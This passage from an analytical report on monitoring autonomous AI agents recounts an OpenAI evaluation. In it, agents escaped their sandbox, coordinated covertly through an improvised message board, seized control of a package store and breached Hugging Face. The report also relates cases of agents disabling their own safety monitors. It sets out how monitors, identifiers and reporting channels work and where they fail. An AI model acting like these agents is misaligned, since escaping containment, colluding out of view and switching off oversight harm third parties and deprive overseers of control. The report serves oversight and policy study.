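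OpenAI staff still noticed parts of the episode several times:

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the board |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders traced unusual network activity to ExploitGym and an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
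| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package store | OpenAI rebuilt the store, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

More data would not have solved any of these problems. On 27 June, responders had the data and recognised the board, but they let the evaluation continue. The alert may have seemed less alarming because people expect a hacking test to produce hacking. On 5 July, OpenAI acted firmly against the break-in, but its leaders did not understand that the agents were cooperating. The rebuild happened to erase the board, and the agents had a new one two days later. During the attack itself, no monitor read the transcripts as they accumulated.

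Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

### Who recognised the attack first

Hugging Face recognised the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, although it had none of the agents' prompts or reasoning. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that the connection between several alerts exposed the break-in. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of days.

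The company first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware instead. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still didn't know which model had powered the agents.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert of 19 July came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems, and nothing at first connected it to Hugging Face. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to help revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's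 package store in its own records. OpenAI (2026) announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI identified its own agents by comparing a few credentials with another company's records. This happened nine days after the attack began and 23 days after OpenAI's responders had traced the message board. OpenAI already had the credentials, so it would probably have identified the agents eventually, but Hugging Face's investigation made this much quicker.

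Understanding the transcripts took longer. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free API credits. Most transcripts were so long, often many millions of tokens, that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

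The agents' motive is also open to interpretation. OpenAI's July announcement said they broke in to get the test's solutions, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents believed the program would check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's version had no such check.

OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which did not cover OpenAI's response or its planned fixes. The account of what OpenAI monitored, and what its staff knew and when, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

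### OpenAI's monitoring since the attack

In August, OpenAI began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in evaluations. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If the staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

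OpenAI also planned new rules for reporting problems internally, with "unauthorized cross-agent or cross-run coordination" among the triggers. That trigger is close to the category missing from all three developers' customer usage policies.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the detection system OpenAI had by then. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system has several layers. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read a full transcript to decide whether a person should step in. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as its internal use of Codex.

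When OpenAI replayed the July activity through this system, it alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but a replay tests only whether the alarm goes off, not whether anyone acts on it. An alarm went off on 27 June, and the evaluation continued anyway. OpenAI also knew what the July agents had done and had used that knowledge to improve the monitoring it applied to old transcripts, so a new kind of episode might be harder to catch.

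A case from September is better evidence because it happened during live training. A model reached the internet without permission, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI's monitoring still had gaps in October. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two agents switched off or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs, and that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off.

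### From full logs to outside harnesses

OpenAI had fuller access to these agents than any developer has to OpenClaw agents and still recognised the episode late. That does not necessarily mean that developers find it even harder to recognise episodes in outside harnesses.

The premise about access is largely true. OpenAI controlled the harness, the test machines and the package store that carried the messages. It could collect a transcript of each agent's run, and no customer's contract limited what it kept. A developer serving OpenClaw agents usually has none of these advantages. The difference is smaller for the chain of thought, because a model running on its developer's servers generates its reasoning there no matter which harness sent the request.

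OpenAI was also late, and didn't connect the agents to Hugging Face until 20 July. Some of its staff had recognised the message board weeks earlier but hadn't understood how much it mattered.

But the conclusion doesn't follow from these two facts. OpenAI had no monitor reading the evaluations during the attack, so the delay is weak evidence about how hard the pattern was to recognise. The replay suggests it was fairly easy. Episodes in outside harnesses are probably harder to recognise, but for other reasons. Developers can't reliably link the requests, the owners may be unconnected, and the agents may run on several companies' models. The July case is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a developer can have nearly complete logs and still fail to recognise an episode or act on it.

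One objection is that OpenAI may watch its customers more closely than it watched its own evaluations. OpenAI says the classifiers it uses for customers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, Codex's auto-review, which has a second model check risky tool calls, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's harness and system prompt could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold.

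These results come from OpenAI alone, and much of the protection is built into its own products. An OpenClaw agent has its own harness and system prompt and doesn't pass through Codex's auto-review, so OpenAI would have to rely mostly on the classifiers. They might well catch hacking on this scale, but probably not agents sharing advice about ticket limits. Stricter safeguards can also block legitimate security work. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack.

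The July agents also had much more in common than agents run by strangers do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents therefore had the same reason to cheat. Nearly all ran on the same model, which had sometimes been rewarded in training for cooperating through improvised channels. Agents on Moltbook had many different jobs and rarely had conversations with each other, so a coordinated attack like this one seems much less likely there.

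The similarity also made the July agents easier to find. They started their messages with the same two letters, so OpenAI could find 1,196 transcripts with a simple search for those letters and the board's location. No agent in the evaluation had permission to use the board, so nearly every match was worth examining. A developer could search its customers' requests for Moltbook's address just as easily, but most matches would come from agents visiting a forum their owners had told them to join.

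The July failure may also have been a lapse of attention that OpenAI has since fixed. The September case supports this for OpenAI's own training and evaluations, though the October gaps show that the fix was incomplete. It is less clear how much of the fix applies to customers' agents, because OpenAI extended the monitoring requirement to all tool use by its most capable models, Astra, but lists this among its rules for research workloads.

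It would also be harder for OpenAI to stop other people's agents. When OpenAI pauses its own experiment for half an hour over what may be a false alarm, only its own researchers lose time, but pausing customers' agents could interrupt thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. OpenAI could stop every agent in the July evaluation by blocking ExploitGym, but it could cut off strangers' agents only if they used its models.

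## What would make such episodes visible, and at what cost

A model developer sees only fragments of what its customers' agents do, and better monitoring of its own experiments would do little to change that. Several proposals would bring more of the fragments together, from a label that a harness attaches to each request to laws that require developers to report serious incidents. Each would give the new information to a different party, such as a website, an agent's owner or a model developer, and these parties can't all stop the same things.

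### Session identifiers from harnesses

OpenClaw could label its requests the way Claude Code already does. At the start of a run, the harness would generate a random string and send it with every request, and each sub-agent would send its own string along with its parent's. The developer could then put the run's requests in order even where matching their text fails, for example after the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary.

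OpenClaw's maintainers could probably add this with little work. The developers would have to agree on where the identifier goes.

The label would help only with one agent's work. Ana's label has no connection to Chen's, so it wouldn't expose the ticket episode. How much it reveals about that agent depends on how long it lasts. If OpenClaw created a new label at each half-hourly wake-up, Anthropic would still have 48 separate runs a day, whereas a label that lasted for the agent's whole life would let Anthropic follow months of work. If the harness also sent the same label to every developer, two companies could later match their logs and reconstruct a run that the owner had split between them.

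The longer the label lasts and the more companies receive it, the more privacy the owner gives up. The label gives the developer no new text, but the joined record of a personal assistant may cover someone's email, health and finances. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, warns that OpenClaw's users may not know what data their agent will access or disclose, and gives exposure to the model provider as an example. OpenClaw's incognito mode skips the usual transcript on disk, but the provider still receives every message, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026). Krebs on Security quotes a researcher who found hundreds of OpenClaw servers exposed online, from which an intruder could take months of private messages and attachments. A developer's joined logs would be similarly valuable to an intruder.

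In its February study, Anthropic asked for ways to link requests into sessions while preserving privacy. Strings that expire after each run would help, but privacy also depends on who may read the linked records. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggest limiting the detail and number of records that anyone can see, and releasing identifiable ones only for a compelling reason or after an independent adjudicator approves. A developer could follow this by linking requests automatically but letting staff read a session only after a classifier has flagged something in it.

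An owner could also delete the label from OpenClaw's code or send a new one with each request. A developer that trusted such labels would be worse off than one that compared the text, so developers should treat the labels as hints. The labels would still help developers track the many owners who have no reason to tamper with them, including those whose agents cause harm by accident.

### What the host of a harness can observe

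Whoever runs the harness has a much better record than a session identifier could give the model's developer. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's own arrangements. Codex can export a log of user prompts, decisions to approve or refuse tool calls, tool results, and each network connection that a proxy allowed or blocked.

OpenAI uses these logs together with ordinary security software. The software might show that Codex started an unusual process, but not why. An AI agent then reads the original request, the tool activity, the approvals and the network decisions, and gives its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the event was expected, an honest mistake or something serious.

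The network record is the biggest difference from an API log. When Ana's harness reports that a post succeeded, Anthropic cannot verify the report, but a host with a network proxy can check whether the connection took place.

*OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also runs OpenClaw agents internally, with full access to codebases and plug-ins. One of them, Androidclaw, answers questions in staff chat channels. If someone reports a broken build, it can find the code change responsible and fix it. In *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*, OpenAI names the parts of its setup: trusted control-plane services (the software that manages the agents from outside), Codex's sandboxing, auto-review, agent identity and observability. OpenAI is the employer, host and model developer here, so nearly every record in the earlier comparison of developer, forum and owner belongs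 to OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, states that the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools, but only "most" settings across internal and external deployment combined. The complete coverage doesn't extend to its customers' agents.

OpenClaw Enterprise would let other organisations keep records of this kind. OpenAI started it and donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation, and Red Hat and NVIDIA have since helped develop it. An organisation installs it on its own infrastructure and can swap the model, the harness or the sandbox. Lin considers it ready for internal pilots. If Ana, Ben and Chen worked for one company that used it, the company's security team could follow the ticket script from Chen's agent to Ana's, even though three developers served the models. The company's use of it would not give those developers any more information.

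More logs don't guarantee that anyone understands them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that software agents, unlike human ones, can automatically keep detailed records of what they do, but that they also work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

A developer can see what a host sees of customers' agents by selling a hosted harness. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes one in which a customer's application sends a task and OpenAI runs the Codex harness, sends out the tool calls and receives the results. But if developers treated hosting as a requirement for visibility, safety would become an argument for abandoning independent harnesses.

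FitzGerald (2026), in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, explains what users would lose if one company supplied both the model and the agent. An OpenClaw owner can change models with a one-line command. A company that supplies both collects intimate data about its users and can steer them to its own products. FitzGerald compares this to Google burying rival shopping services in its search results, for which it was fined €2.4 billion. Steinberger expresses a similar hope for his project in *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future*, calling it a place for people who want to own their data.

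I think this objection succeeds against compulsory hosting by developers, but it doesn't apply to good logs as such.

Owners and independent hosts can keep them too, and hand over the relevant part when something goes wrong, but until then nobody would be monitoring activity across organisations.

### Identifiers that websites can read

An agent identifier goes to the websites and people an agent deals with, while a session identifier goes to the model's developer. Chan and colleagues describe choices about which of the agent's outputs carry the agent identifier, who can read it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent is involved. It could come with an "agent card" listing such things as the underlying model, the tools, the owner's goal and the people responsible. If a regulator heard that an agent was running financial scams, it could use the identifier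 to find the card and ask the company serving the agent to investigate or shut it down.

This is the only proposal likely to expose Dana's and Eli's agents, which fill a clinic's calendar by taking turns reserving and releasing appointments. With identifiers, the booking system could detect that the same two agents kept alternating. Chan and colleagues suggest this kind of monitoring, in which a system tracks the agents in an interaction and raises an alarm when their combined activity passes a threshold.

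Their main design assumes that the company serving the agent, or its model, can attach the identifier to the agent's outputs. That works poorly for OpenClaw, because the owner's harness sends the web request. Anthropic could put an identifier in Claude's tool call, but the harness could drop it. So the harness's developers, the website's operators and whoever issues the identifiers would all have to cooperate.

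Chan and colleagues note that users may run agents themselves or combine systems from several companies, sometimes to avoid detection. They suggest that cloud companies could help by watching for deployments that use a lot of computing power. One OpenClaw agent on a small rented server would fall far below any sensible threshold for such monitoring.

Support for the idea has grown faster than the systems to carry it out. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urged governments to back standards for identifiers that show when someone is dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), on which Chan also worked, says agents will need shared systems comparable to HTTPS, the protocol that secures web connections. These systems would attribute actions, shape interactions, and detect and remedy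 harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the infrastructure for detection and remedy as less mature.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up the question in February 2026 with a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on identifying, authorising and auditing agents, and on non-repudiation, which means having evidence that stops someone from later denying an action. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would examine how to trace an action to the agent that took it and then to the person who delegated the authority. It would adapt existing login standards such as OAuth rather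 than invent new ones.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and Galluzzo (2026) was due to discuss the next steps in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* on 10 November. But *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page from NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, still describes a potential project whose scope and feasibility are undecided. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* adds that the project concerns enterprise settings and should produce a practical guide. A company could use such a guide to find out which of its agents sent an email. The guide would be much less help in identifying strangers' agents on a public forum, unless the forum required the same credentials.

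Identifiers threaten the anonymity of agents' owners. If an agent asks about an illness on its owner's behalf, a record of the agent's activity is close to a record of the owner's, and Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use such records for surveillance. One answer is to use pseudonyms, so that the website would see a stable code and the issuer would disclose the name behind it only through a legal process.

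Websites would also have to decide whose codes to accept. If they accepted only codes from a few large companies, an agent running on a homemade harness could be shut out of much of the web. A harness could instead create its own cryptographic key and sign its requests, which would prove that they came from the same agent without identifying anyone. But one person could create keys in bulk as easily as Gal Nagli's agent registered Moltbook accounts. An open system would therefore reveal repeat behaviour by one agent, but showing that many agents belong to one owner would require some check on the owner's identity.

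### Reporting channels

A forum operator can see a whole thread and a developer can see the requests behind it, but neither can see both. Chocron and colleagues describe the same gap between the victims of an agent and the company hosting its model, and conclude that neither alone can trace the agent to an account. A report from the operator to the developer would add very little data, perhaps the text of a post, the time and the account name, but it would tell the developer where to look.

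In the ticket example, a moderator could send Chen's script to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Google could find the request that produced it, and Anthropic could find the agents that read and ran it. Reporting therefore works best for episodes among unconnected owners, because someone who has already recognised the pattern gives the developers something to search for.

OpenClaw already has channels with large companies for dealing with software faults. In a post about its security work, OpenClaw describes a direct line to Tencent's internal security team for exchanging vulnerabilities, and says OpenAI has given the project its Codex Security tool to find and fix flaws. Neither is meant to catch an agent giving bad advice, which can happen even when the software has no faults.

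OpenClaw's maintainers would be a less useful source of reports than a forum, because the project doesn't hold its users' conversations. They could pass on complaints, or tell model developers that a new release will change the prompts of thousands of agents at once. They would need to add telemetry to detect and report episodes, and many users would resent it and could remove it.

Developers can send warnings in the other direction. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *What Also Happened*, OpenAI says it has notified dozens of third parties whose security its models may have bypassed or whose websites they may have harmed. It also publishes anonymised summaries. thezvi complains that the disclosures have been slow. Those cases involved OpenAI's own models misbehaving, whereas a warning about a customer's agent could also reveal confidential information about the customer.

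If anyone could report an agent, people could use reports against rivals or critics, and a search for a popular post would return many people whose agents merely read it. Chocron and colleagues would therefore accept requests only from authenticated bodies with a legitimate basis, such as a platform's abuse team or a law-enforcement agency. The developer would limit and record their requests and search only a narrow period. These checks slow the process down, but Chocron and colleagues argue that the current alternative, a separate investigation across several organisations for each incident, can't keep up with the number of agents.

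Their proposal also deals with owners who try to evade a search. If paraphrasing would destroy a planted reference code, the investigator can instead use features that the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of subject, layout and style on a web page. If the software strips those out, the agent can't do its task properly.

### Sharing among developers

Developers could also share what they see directly with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The Forum focuses on risks to public safety and national security, so an agent that broke into companies' networks would probably count as a threat, but agents exchanging tips about ticket limits probably wouldn't. The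 announced categories also don't mention agents influencing one another.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked AI labs, security vendors, enterprises and maintainers to share "validated findings, fixes, and practical playbooks" (Help Net Security, *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, 2026). This would spread lessons from incidents that a company has already understood, which is different from combining scattered signals to discover a new incident.

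Developers could discover such an episode by exchanging hashes of long, distinctive passages that their classifiers had flagged. If Google flagged Chen's script and shared hashes of its parts, Anthropic could check whether the same parts had appeared in its own customers' requests, without either company sending the other a readable prompt. Small edits to the script would prevent some matches but not all. The harder problem is that Google would first have to flag the script, which looks like ordinary web automation.

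A scheme limited to the large American developers would miss much of the activity, because StepFun, DeepSeek and MiniMax supplied most of the tokens in OpenRouter's ranking for OpenClaw. Routers and companies that host open-weight models would also need to join.

Competition law is a serious obstacle because these companies are rivals. Exchanging customer lists could let them learn about each other's business. If they shared lists of banned accounts, a mistake like the Codex bans could shut someone out of every major model at once. They could also use those lists against a harness that competes with their own.

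Sharing text patterns instead of names would avoid most of this, provided each company investigated its own accounts and made its own decision. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a precedent in 2014, when they stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That reasoning would apply much more clearly to malware passed between agents than to fifty agents praising a cryptocurrency.

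### Duties to report incidents

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act gives signatories two to fifteen days to file a first report, depending on the harm.

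An episode with no single responsible model can qualify, because the Act covers incidents to which a system leads "directly or indirectly". If agents on Claude, Gemini and an OpenAI model together disrupted a hospital, each developer might have to report its model's part, but would first have to learn that its model was involved. The code suggests that developers look beyond their logs to media reports, social media posts and research papers, where most of the evidence about Moltbook appeared.

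California's SB 53, a law on frontier models signed in September 2025, has a higher threshold. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model needs only to contribute materially to the harm, so harm to which several models contributed could qualify. They also include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, under conditions that greatly increase catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

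These duties give developers no new data, because developers report only what they have already recognised. The thresholds also exclude nearly everything that OpenClaw agents are known to have done. Lower thresholds would produce reports of smaller episodes, but also thousands about spam and rude posts. A regulator could ask for brief reports of near misses involving several owners' agents, and might then notice that three companies had described parts of the same event.

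The duties fall on companies that develop models. Extending them to harness projects would burden volunteers who have no records to report from, and might discourage people from publishing such software.

### The Moltbook threads and MJ Rathbun

The table shows who could have learned of each case first if the measure had been in place and the people involved had used it.

| Measure | Moltbook threads | MJ Rathbun |
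|---|---|---|
| Session identifiers | Each developer, for its own agents' visits, as they happened | The developer whose model wrote the attack, for its share of the run, the same day |
| Logs kept by the host | Each owner, for their own agents, at once | The owner, across all the models, at once |
| Agent identifiers tied to a verified owner | Moltbook, when the accounts registered | GitHub, when the agent first offered code |
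| Reports to developers | The developers, within days | The developers, within about a day of the post |
| Sharing among developers | The others, after one developer had flagged a text | The others, after one developer had flagged the attack |
| Incident-reporting duties | Nobody | Probably nobody |

On Moltbook, verified identifiers would have helped most in distinguishing real episodes from the activity of many accounts with one owner. The forum's operators could have seen one person registering accounts in bulk as it happened, but they still would not have known which agents acted on what they read.

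The developers could have answered that question if Riegler and Gautam had reported to them the posts with embedded instructions that they collected in the first 72 hours. Each company could then have searched for agents that received the instructions and went on to try to carry them out. Google's 55-day retention period would have left it ample time to do this. Moltbook could have reported the posts sooner, but it had left its database open to strangers, so it may not have been watching for such posts either.

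In the MJ Rathbun case, the developer whose model wrote the attack could have recognised it from one request, so session identifiers would mainly have helped to explain what led the agent to write it. An identifier shared by all the developers would have helped more, because they could have combined their parts of the run, which the owner said was split among them.

A planted marker could have worked without any change to OpenClaw. The agent was still active on GitHub after it published the post on 11 February. GitHub could have put a reference code in a reply that the agent was likely to read and asked the main model developers to search for it. Any developer whose model processed the reply could have found the account, perhaps within hours, and checked the surrounding requests for an order from the owner. If the agent had been using a model on the owner's hardware when it read the reply,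 the search would have found nothing until the owner switched back to a developer's hosted model and the harness resent the conversation.

Whoever found the account would still have had to decide what to do about it. The owner already had the complete record on the agent's machine, knew from the agent that people were criticising it, and left it running for six days.
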